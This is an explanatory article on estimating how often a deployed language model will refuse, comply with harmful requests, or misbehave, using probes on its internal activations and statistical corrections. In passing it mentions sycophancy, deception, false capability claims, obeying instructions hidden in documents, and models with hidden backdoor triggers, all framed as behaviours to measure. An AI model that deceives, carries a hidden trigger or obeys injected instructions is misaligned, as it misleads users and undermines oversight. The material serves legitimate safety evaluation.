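# Predicting a deployed model's population-level behaviour from its internal activations

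## What is forecast, and from which measurements

Forecasting a deployed language model's behaviour from its internal activations means estimating how often the model will do some defined thing, such as refusing a harmless request, across all its users. A developer or auditor bases the estimate on numbers recorded inside the model while it processes a small sample of prompts. Developers want such estimates before a release because nobody can read billions of answers in advance, and a test of a few thousand prompts may contain no instance of the behaviour that worries them. The method draws on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and survey statistics, which estimates a population's average from a sample. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, but no published study appears to have forecast a live deployment's rate from activations and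 then compared the forecast with the outcome, so several parts of the method rest on inference.

### From a prompt to an answer

The prompt, here, means everything the model receives before it answers: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the lists. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their output to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the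 rule for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the running total after layer ℓ, called the residual stream, and h′(ℓ) is the total between the two steps. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position. In Qwen3.5-9B, the model that He and Jiralerspong studied in *Context-Answer Metamodels* (2026), each activation has 4,096 numbers.

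After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The draw is the only random step, so the same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, even when the answers differ.

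A token's activation can reflect only the text up to that token, so only the activation at the prompt's last token can reflect the whole prompt. *PreMaQ* (2026), which predicts the quality of generated code, therefore measures activations at that token. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, observed this effect on one set of multiple-choice questions, where predictions from tokens early in the question were close to chance and improved abruptly at the final tokens.

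A probe is a small model that researchers train to make predictions from the activations of a larger model, which stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score, usually between 0 and 1. For example, Ashok and May trained linear probes on activations from layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to predict which answer the model would give after writing out its reasoning.

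### The behaviour rate

If a model answers the same prompt x many times, the share of answers that show the behaviour approaches a number that *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the elicitation probability, p(x). The behaviour rate R is the average of p(x) over prompts drawn from the target population, which is the set of users and prompts the forecast covers.

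A single answer is a poor guide to p(x). Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers per request from each model, five at each of four temperatures. A second language model, acting as grader, sorted the answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Three of the prompts that Larsen gives as examples of instability came out like this:

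| Prompt | Refused | Partly complied | Complied | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Request for harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Request for a copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.15 |

If full compliance is the behaviour and these shares are the true probabilities, the rate over the three prompts is 0.30. Yet an evaluator who collects one answer to each prompt will see no full compliance in about a third of attempts (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.85 ≈ 0.33). Even 20 answers to a prompt give only a rough estimate, since 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.57. The shares also combine answers from four temperatures, so none of them is p(x) for one fixed setting.

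Most of Larsen's prompts were steadier than these. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of Larsen's prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. When all 20 labels are the same, the sample is too small to show whether the probability of a different label is zero or 1%, and that difference matters a great deal once a model answers millions of prompts.

Jones and colleagues use two quantities that are easy to confuse with R. Their "behavior frequency" is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it is zero for the three prompts above, although the rate is 30%. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each prompt once, which is about 67% for the same prompts.

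Predicting an average is in one respect easier than predicting single answers. If p(x) is 0.4, even perfect knowledge of p(x) leaves the next answer uncertain, but over thousands of prompts this randomness mostly averages out. One sampled answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of R, provided that the prompts represent the population. The variance of a single answer, R(1 − R), is the sum of the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which comes from sampling the answer, and the variance of p(x) between prompts. For the three prompts, these are 0.198 and 0.012, so knowing each p(x) exactly would remove most of the variance. In a population where almost every prompt has a probability close to 0 or 1, that knowledge would remove very little, and a perfect probe would need nearly as many prompts for the same precision as an evaluator who samples one answer to each.

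The average is harder in another respect, because it depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but halves the forecast rate. A constant score equal to R has an AUROC of only 0.5 but gives the average exactly. Ashok and May also let their probes abstain. On three datasets where the model had to either answer or decline, the probes gave a confident prediction for roughly 15%, 44% and 83% of the prompts, and were right more than 90% of the time when they did. Abstaining suits a system that intercepts individual answers, but a rate forecast also needs a value for the remaining prompts, which are likely to be the undecided ones.

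### What a complete forecast states

A usable forecast might read: "in the four weeks after release, between 5 and 20 of every 100,000 answers in consumer chat will claim a web search that did not take place". Even that leaves out half of what a reader needs in order to check it. The full list is longer:

- The behaviour, and the unit that the forecast counts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's GPT-5-series models from regenerated answers. They sampled user turns uniformly and graded only the final answer. Heavy users weigh more in such a rate, which is a share of answers and not of people.
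- The grader. Larsen's estimate of how many prompts drew inconsistent answers from Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with one grading model and 27.3% with another.
- The model version and system prompt. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, and updates to the system prompt were among the possible causes.
- The decoding settings: temperature, any cap on answer length, and the template that formats the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B the share of Larsen's prompts with inconsistent labels rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one.
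- The population, including whom it leaves out. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues used came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. It excluded business accounts, programmatic access, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.
- The period, since world events, new features and the time of year all change what people ask.
- An interval, with a statement of the errors it covers. An interval that reflects only the luck of which prompts entered the sample will be too narrow if the grader or the probe is also wrong.

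Williams and colleagues froze the grading instructions for each behaviour before release and later applied the same instructions to real traffic. If the instructions change in between, a forecast can be wrong, or appear right, because the definition of the behaviour changed.

### More prompts, other users, another model

The measurement set is the set of prompts used to record activations. These prompts come from a source population, and the difficulty of the forecast depends on how much that population differs from the target population.

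The easiest case is estimating one model's behaviour across all of last week's conversations from a sample of a thousand of them. Sampling theory covers this well, except for very rare behaviours. Jones and colleagues work in this setting. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they extrapolate only to a larger number of queries, for instance from 900 to 90,000.

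Forecasting for a different population is harder because its users may send a different mix of prompts, which changes the average even if p(x) stays the same for every prompt. Reweighting the old sample can correct for this if it contains some prompts of every relevant kind. Reweighting cannot reveal whether prompts with similar measured features carry a different risk among the new users, which would be a worse problem.

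When the model changes, p(x) and the activations change even for the same prompt, so a probe fitted to the old version may give meaningless scores on the new one. The population of prompts also tends to change with the model, because a more capable model attracts new uses. Williams and colleagues separated the two effects by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from GPT-5.2's users and, for comparison, prompts from its own users. Because the same model answered both sets, any difference in behaviour rates between them comes from the prompts. They used generated answers, and nobody appears to have done the equivalent with activations against live traffic.

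### What activations could add

The main reason to forecast from activations is that it takes less computation than sampling answers. Recording activations takes one pass over the prompt, whereas generating an answer takes a further pass for each token, and estimating p(x) takes many answers. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. Ashok and May stopped generation early whenever the probe's prediction was confident enough, which cut computation on 27 text-classification datasets by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by no more than 1.4 percentage points on any of them. However, the probe must first be trained on examples with known outcomes, which somebody has to generate and grade. Fewer than a thousand examples were often enough in Ashok and May's tests.

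Activations might also give a graded signal where sampled answers give none. If a behaviour occurs in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no cases about nine times in ten, and that result would look the same for a behaviour a hundred times rarer. Probe scores still vary among those 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues showed that graded values of this kind can support forecasts, but they took theirs from the model's output probabilities and from repeated sampling. Whether a probe's scores follow p(x) closely enough at such low levels needs to be tested separately.

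A third advantage is early warning. He and Jiralerspong point out that a prediction from the prompt comes before the model starts to answer, whereas sampling reveals a behaviour only after it has occurred. But Ashok and May's probes did worse when answers were long, and failed when the outcome depended on knowledge the model lacked, such as whether its own answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong.

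None of this shows that activations are necessary. The words of the prompt also carry information and take less work to analyse. Larsen predicted which prompts would be unstable from surface features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, with an AUROC of 0.73. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares its probes with predictors that use only word frequencies or prompt length. A forecast from activations should beat baselines like these to justify the extra access to the model.

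### Readable but not used

The oldest objection to probes is that an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. In an example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output depends only on i + j + k. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, yet changing that value would not change the output. A probe's poor performance also doesn't prove that an activation is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though probes could extract little of the count from them.

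Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also produce a language model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements falsely, split its activations into many component features, and deleted some of them. Deleting 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the True/False answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random features. Deleting 54 shared features flipped 27%. On statements not used to select the features, the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller (12% against 8.5%), so the probe-only features had some influence. The study covers one model and one artificial task, but it shows that a probe's weights do not identify what produces the answer.

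The objection matters less for a forecast than for an explanation, because a probe can estimate a behaviour's rate from a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour without causing it. Barez and colleagues similarly accept probes for early detection and triage. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in which a simple probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But they list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" among the inappropriate uses, and a forecast that informs a release decision comes close to that. Such a forecast can fail when the signal no longer accompanies the behaviour in a new population. For example, if refusals in the source population cluster in medical questions, a probe may learn to score medical vocabulary.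 It would then overestimate refusals for a hospital's staff, whose medical questions the model mostly answers.

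## Predicting answers from the activations of the prompt

A probe picks up whatever signal separates its training examples, so most of the work in building one goes into collecting those examples. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw prompts from the source population, complete with system prompt and earlier turns, and set some aside for a final test.
2. Sample several answers to every prompt, at the decoding settings that users will get.
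3. Have the grader mark each answer, and note for each prompt the fraction of answers that show the behaviour.
4. Run the model over each prompt and save its activations at several layers and token positions.
5. Fit a probe for each candidate layer and position, so that it predicts the fraction from the activation.
6. Choose between the candidates on prompts that played no part in the fitting, then measure the winner once on the prompts from step 1.

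No prompt must appear in both the training and test sets. All answers to a prompt share one activation, so a probe that memorised a prompt in training would do well on its other answers in the test set. Prompts written to the same pattern cause a milder form of this problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests, using 450 prompts in which harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with harmful ones. Each test used a type of harmless request that was absent from training, together with its harmful counterpart, so a probe could not succeed by remembering the word "kill".

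### Fitting the probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. If h(x) is the activation for prompt x, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant, the probe's estimate of the elicitation probability is

p̂(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts the weighted sum w·h(x) + b into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (1.2, −0.4, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 1.0, −0.6) and b = −1. The sum is 0.96 − 0.40 − 0.30 − 1 = −0.74, which the sigmoid converts to 0.32.

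If 3 of 10 sampled answers to that prompt showed the behaviour, the observed fraction y is 0.3 and the estimate is close. Training searches for the w and b that minimise this sum over the training prompts:

−Σ [y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)] + λ‖w‖²

Each prompt's contribution to the first part is smallest when p̂ equals y. Entering the ten answers as ten separate examples, three labelled 1 and seven labelled 0, would give the same probe if λ were rescaled. The second part penalises large weights. This matters because a measurement set often has fewer prompts than an activation has numbers, and a probe with 4,096 free weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a few hundred prompts.

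In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the fraction of a model's answers to a prompt that would show a given behaviour. They studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, some of the ten sampled answers showed the behaviour and others did not, so a label from a single answer would have misdescribed those prompts.

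They also probed the activation at the end of every sentence of the reasoning and the answer, labelling each one by sampling ten fresh continuations from that point. The estimates typically differed from the observed fraction by 0.1 to 0.2 for refusal, sycophancy and hidden instructions, and by about 0.2 to 0.3 for three sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes such as wealth-seeking. Some of this error comes from the labels. If the true probability is 0.3, the fraction among ten answers differs from it by 0.11 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to be wrong by that much. To measure a probe's accuracy, evaluators should therefore sample more answers for the test prompts than for the training prompts.

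Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of finished answers, where the behaviour has already happened, and applied them earlier in the text. These probes predicted the outcome considerably worse than probes trained on what comes before the answer, and the gap was largest early in the reasoning. A detector that recognises refusals in finished text therefore can't replace a probe trained on the earlier activations.

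### Choosing a layer and a type of probe

A model with 32 layers produces at least 32 activations for every token. In the studies that compared layers, the first few usually gave poor predictions, and the best layer depended on the behaviour. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted six properties of answers from the prompt's activations, mostly in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Middle layers best predicted an answer's length and the number of reasoning steps. Later layers best predicted which animal the model would put in a story and which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning. For correctness and factual consistency, the layer made little difference beyond the first few. Ashok and May found no general rule for choosing between middle and late layers.

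The layer has to be chosen on data that is not used for testing. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether models would answer trivia questions correctly. It used 10,000 questions to choose a layer and left them out of the later tests. The best layer was usually in the second half of the model. Tsatsos had far fewer prompts and repeated the selection in each of eight rounds of training. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. In such cases, several layers probably do about equally well, and the choice between them is down to chance. The chosen layer's score on the selection prompts is then slightly too high, so the last step of the procedure measures it on new prompts.

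*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), a study of answer length, joins the activations of all layers into one vector to avoid having to choose a single layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe then has about 135,000 weights, which would be risky with a small measurement set. Most of the study's datasets had several thousand training prompts.

Nonlinear probes seem to add little when the target is a single behaviour. Dong and colleagues used small networks with one hidden layer and varied its size from 1 to 1,024 units. Performance stopped improving at around 8 units for correctness and factual consistency, 16 for length and reasoning steps, and 32 for the choice of an animal or an option. Kortukov and colleagues found that such networks only slightly outperformed linear probes.

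Dong and colleagues also balanced their data so that each class was equally common. Balancing helps a probe distinguish the classes, but it gives the probe the wrong base rates. A probe trained on equal numbers of refusals and normal answers will greatly overestimate the refusal rate in a population where refusals are rare, unless someone corrects the constant b afterwards.

### Refusals and format failures

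Ashok and May wanted to act on individual predictions, so they needed a rule for when to trust the probe. After training, they ran the probe on a separate validation set and looked for the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of its predictions were right. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 validation prompts, on 87% of the 500 where its confidence exceeds 0.8, and on 91% of the 300 where it exceeds 0.9. The threshold would then be about 0.9. When the probe's confidence is lower, the model answers as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe makes no predictions.

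Ashok and May describe this as conformal prediction, a family of methods with guaranteed error rates. The guarantee requires the validation prompts and the later prompts to be exchangeable, as they are when both are drawn at random from one population. The standard conformal method limits how often a set of candidate answers misses the right one across all inputs. Its guarantee does not automatically extend to a threshold chosen for its observed accuracy on the validation set. In one of their tests, confident predictions were 84% accurate, below the 90% target.

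How often the probe was confident varied widely between behaviours. When the model had to either answer or decline, the probe was confident most often on a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, and much less often on questions that might be unanswerable. Ashok and May also asked the model to answer in a fixed format, either exactly three bullet points or JSON with specified fields. Failures to produce valid JSON were harder to predict than failures in the bullet points. The probe was confident on somewhat more than 8% of the questions in two of the three JSON datasets, and made no predictions on the third. When the probe predicted whether the model would express or show low confidence in its answer, it was typically confident on about 4% of the questions.

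The probes were only slightly less accurate on longer answers. The correlation between accuracy and answer length was about −0.06, compared with −0.004 for prompt length. Some effect is expected, because the model makes choices while writing that no measurement of the prompt can anticipate. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, a reasoning model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when its own text began "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Such choices limit predictions of a single answer more than forecasts of how often a behaviour occurs.

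Results from small models may understate how accurate probes can be in larger ones. Ashok and May's probes were more accurate for a 70-billion-parameter model than for models with 3 and 8 billion, and Dong and colleagues found the same trend within each model family they tested. However, none of the models in these studies had more than 72 billion parameters, so we can only guess whether the trend continues in the largest commercial systems.

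### Correctness

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler readout than logistic regression. They averaged the activations of all questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction w. The score of a new question is its position along that direction:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score ranks questions and does not give a probability, so a rate forecast would need a further step to convert it.

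They applied this to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with one answer per question at temperature zero. On trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. The most useful result for a small measurement set is that the direction worked well after training on as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the performance of the full set of about 48,500. Some models answered "I don't know" without being instructed to, and those questions had the lowest scores, which suggests that the direction also reflects the model's confidence.

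This appears to contradict Ashok and May, whose probes were close to chance at predicting wrong answers. The questions may explain the difference. Ashok and May used multiple-choice questions with two options, where guessing is right half the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose open questions to avoid lucky guesses. Whether a model can answer an open trivia question also depends partly on how obscure the subject is, which is apparent from the question itself. The same direction was nearly useless for school mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60, even though the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

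### Length

Answer length is a convenient test case because measuring it requires no grader. Merzouk and colleagues used probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict the number of tokens in the answer, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a baseline, they always guessed the median answer length in the test set. In two artificial tasks, the prompt determines the answer's length. One of these asks the model to count down from a given number, and for Llama 3.1 8B the error on this task fell from 150 tokens with the baseline to 5 with the probe. The improvement was smaller on ordinary questions and problems, where the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the baseline's.

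For one combination, Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, they also estimated the lowest average error that any forecast from the prompt could achieve. They sampled ten new answers to each problem and measured how far each answer's length was from the median length of the other nine. The average distance was 34.8 tokens. The constant guess was off by an average of 58.7 tokens and the probe by 42.3, so the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement. More studies of behaviour should report a limit of this kind, because an error of 42 tokens is hard to judge without knowing that about 35 of them are unavoidable.

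Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that was cut off at the 1,024-token limit. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 14% to 16% of the answers to competition mathematics problems and 31% to 37.5% of those in a dataset of long reasoning tasks. Forecasting how often a model will write too much would require the excluded answers.

### Forecasting the activations of the answer

The probes above need a new set of graded answers for every behaviour. He and Jiralerspong tried to make most of the training independent of the behaviour. They trained "context-answer metamodels", which use the activations of the prompt to predict the average activation over all tokens of the answer, at the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Their work extends *Affine Anticipation* (2026), in which Jiralerspong, Ramanathan and colleagues fitted similar maps with one sampled answer per prompt.

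He and Jiralerspong used 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations called LMSYS-Chat-1M, and sampled four answers to each. They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖μ̂ᵢ − Āᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖Āᵢ − Ā‖²

where μ̂ᵢ is the forecast for prompt i, Āᵢ is the average over its four sampled answers, and Ā is the average over all prompts. A forecast that gave Ā for every prompt would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. (R² has no connection with the behaviour rate R.) Because Āᵢ comes from only four answers it contains some sampling noise, so even someone who knew the true expected activation would score slightly below 1.

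The table gives results for 3,000 new LMSYS prompts and for WeirdChat and IFEval, two datasets that the metamodels were not trained on. WeirdChat is a catalogue of prompts that cause unexpected behaviour, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Metamodel | Input from the prompt | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
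| Linear | Average over all tokens | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Linear | 32 segments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| MLP | Last token | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MLP | Average over all tokens | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MLP | 32 segments | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| MLP | All tokens, with learned weights | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

He and Jiralerspong made the 32-segment input by dividing the prompt into 32 consecutive parts and averaging the activations within each. The linear metamodel was most accurate with the last token alone, while the MLP gained from the rest of the prompt, especially on the two unfamiliar datasets. But the MLP's advantage depended on the amount of training data, and with few prompts the linear metamodel was more accurate on all three test sets. A linear probe at the last token is therefore probably the better starting point for someone with a few hundred prompts.

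He and Jiralerspong had four answers to each of half a million prompts, or two million answers in total, and they estimate that collecting the activations alone took about 400 GPU-hours. Anyone who already has two million answers from the right population could grade them and count how often a behaviour occurs, without needing a forecast from activations. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the count would give a rate within about 9% of the true one, even in the worst case where all four answers to a prompt always agree.

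The metamodel makes more sense as a shared tool that a developer could train once for a model version, without grading anything, and then use for many behaviours and small sets of prompts. Adding prompts to the training data helped more than adding answers to each prompt. At 100,000 prompts, going from 2 to 16 answers per prompt raised the linear metamodel's R² only from 0.789 to 0.795, and the MLP's from 0.847 to 0.870.

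A high R² does not guarantee a good forecast of behaviour. Much of the variation between answers presumably comes from their subject, language and format, and a metamodel could predict all of that while missing what separates an honest answer from a deceptive one. He and Jiralerspong therefore ran a test with behaviour labels, using GPT-6 Luna as the grader. They trained linear probes on the activations of real answers to 1,596 WeirdChat prompts, then applied them to the forecast activations for 532 other prompts. For comparison, they trained several types of direct probe, which predict behaviour from the prompt's activations, and used the best one.

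The comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when true cases rank near the top and suits uncommon behaviours. The MLP forecast beat the direct probe in all four groups of behaviours: any listed behaviour, safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability, though some of the gains were small. The metamodels for this test had WeirdChat prompts in their training data, so the test does not show how the method handles an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The direct probes also learned from 1,596 prompts, while the metamodel had another 500,000 conversations to learn from, which may explain the gain.

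He and Jiralerspong also forecast the whole distribution of answer activations for a prompt, which could in principle give the probability of an unusual answer. One version places a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the MLP's forecast. The other uses a flow model, a network that turns random noise into possible answer activations. Both predicted fairly well which prompts lead to varied answers, but they overestimated the variance by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 on LMSYS and 1.5 to 2 on the other two datasets.

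That error could be serious for rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour appears only in answers more than three standard deviations from the mean in some direction, and the distribution is Gaussian. The true probability is about 0.13%. A forecast with 1.5 times the correct variance would give 0.7%, and one with twice the correct variance would give 1.7%, which is more than 12 times too high. The measured ratios are averages over all directions, so the error for a particular behaviour could be larger or smaller. In the test with behaviour labels, using the full forecast distribution did not consistently improve on using its mean alone.

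### The text-only control

To test whether the activations help predict the behaviour better than the prompt's text alone, an evaluator trains a second classifier on the same prompts, labels and split, but gives it only the text. If this classifier predicts the behaviour as well as the probe does, the activations have added nothing to the prediction for that population.

Tsatsos turned each prompt into a list of word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the list. He also tried pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and the length of the prompt alone. The character sequences worked best, so he compared the probes with those. On the 450 prompts with shared alarming words, the probes' AUROC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it was higher by 0.03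 to 0.20, depending on the model. The first set was designed to make keywords uninformative, so the second is probably closer to what an evaluator would see. Tsatsos also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did. But all of these probes predicted whether a request was harmful, not what the model would do with it.

Merzouk and colleagues ran the control for answer length on the same mathematics problems for which they had estimated the limit. A regression on word counts and prompt length had an error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the constant guess and 42.3 for the probe. The regression therefore achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

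The comparison in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is less favourable to activations. Their text-only classifier used embeddings, lists of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes to represent the meaning of a text. They trained both methods on trivia questions, then tested them on new trivia questions and on questions about which country a city belongs to. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Trivia: text | Trivia: activations | Cities: text | Cities: activations |
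|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier gave better predictions than the activations for five of the six models. The text classifier was a logistic regression, while the activation probe used a simpler difference of averages, so a logistic probe might have closed some of the gap. On the city questions, the activations gave better predictions for all six models. A text classifier can therefore match or beat a probe on the source population and still do worse on a different one. An evaluator who plans to forecast for other users should run the text control on prompts that resemble those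 users' prompts.

Ashok and May report no text-only control, which their main experiments needed. In many of them, the model had to identify the sentiment, topic or toxicity of a text. A classifier that uses only word counts can often do the same, so it would also predict the model's answers when those are mostly right. The method saves computation either way, but the experiments can't show how much the predictions depended on activations. The same doubt applies to He and Jiralerspong's behaviour results, because they compared their forecasts with those of probes on the prompt's activations but not with those of a text-only classifier.

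Embeddings are a stronger baseline than word counts, so it means little if a probe beats only word counts. A more direct test is to train a third classifier on the embeddings and activations together. If its error on new prompts is clearly lower than that of the classifier trained on embeddings alone, the activations contain information about the behaviour that the embedding classifier did not capture.

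## Turning probe scores into a rate for the population

A probe that beats its text-only control still gives only a score for each prompt, and these scores must be converted into a single rate for the forecast. Machine-learning researchers call this conversion quantification. Four methods are in common use, and two of them can produce rates that differ by a factor of five from the same scores. Which is more accurate depends on how the target population differs from the one the labels came from.

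### Counting flagged prompts

The simplest method is to choose a threshold, flag every prompt that scores above it, and report the share of prompts flagged. Suppose that 2% of the answers in a population show the behaviour. The probe flags 80% of the prompts that lead to it (the true-positive rate, or TPR) and 5% of the others (the false-positive rate, or FPR). The share it flags is then

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065

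The count gives 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and three quarters of the flags are false alarms. Yet the probe ranks prompts well, with an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The count is too high because prompts without the behaviour are 49 times as common as prompts with it, so the small share that the probe wrongly flags outnumbers the true cases.

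The size of the error depends on the true rate:

| True rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

At a true rate of 20%, the probe misses four cases in every 100 prompts and raises four false alarms, so the errors cancel. An evaluator who tests the count on a measurement set with that rate will find no error, and will then report 6.5% for a population whose true rate is 2%. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a quantification competition, warns that counting can be expected to get worse the further the data move from the training set.

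Real graders also make errors this large. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes a set of 4,000 items from peer review for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An automated judge labelled 50% of them positive, while only 28% of the human labels were positive.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more true cases. The two errors cancel at some threshold, but finding it requires knowing the rate. Some researchers have instead trained classifiers specifically for counting, hoping to make correction unnecessary. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) describes conflicting results from work in 2013 that favoured corrected counts and two studies in 2015 that found the specially trained classifiers at least comparable.

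### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the equation above for the true rate:

R̂ = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026) trace the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) credits Forman with the machine-learning version, adjusted count, which dates from the 2000s.

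The correction is valid if the TPR and FPR are the same in the target population as in the labelled data. This holds under prior probability shift, where the behaviour becomes more or less common but the prompts that lead to it, and those that don't, look the same as before. The estimate is very sensitive to departures from this assumption. If the FPR in the new data is 6%, the probe flags 7.5% of prompts, and a correction that still uses 5% gives a rate of 3.3%. If the FPR is 4%, the probe flags 5.5% and the same correction gives 0.7%. If the FPR is 3%, the formula gives a negative rate, which software typically replaces with zero. Such changes are common between datasets, for the same reasons that a probe can stop working on unfamiliar inputs.

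An evaluator with a small labelled sample could make an error of this size even if the data did not change. About 980 of 1,000 labelled prompts do not lead to the behaviour, which is enough to estimate the false positive rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points.

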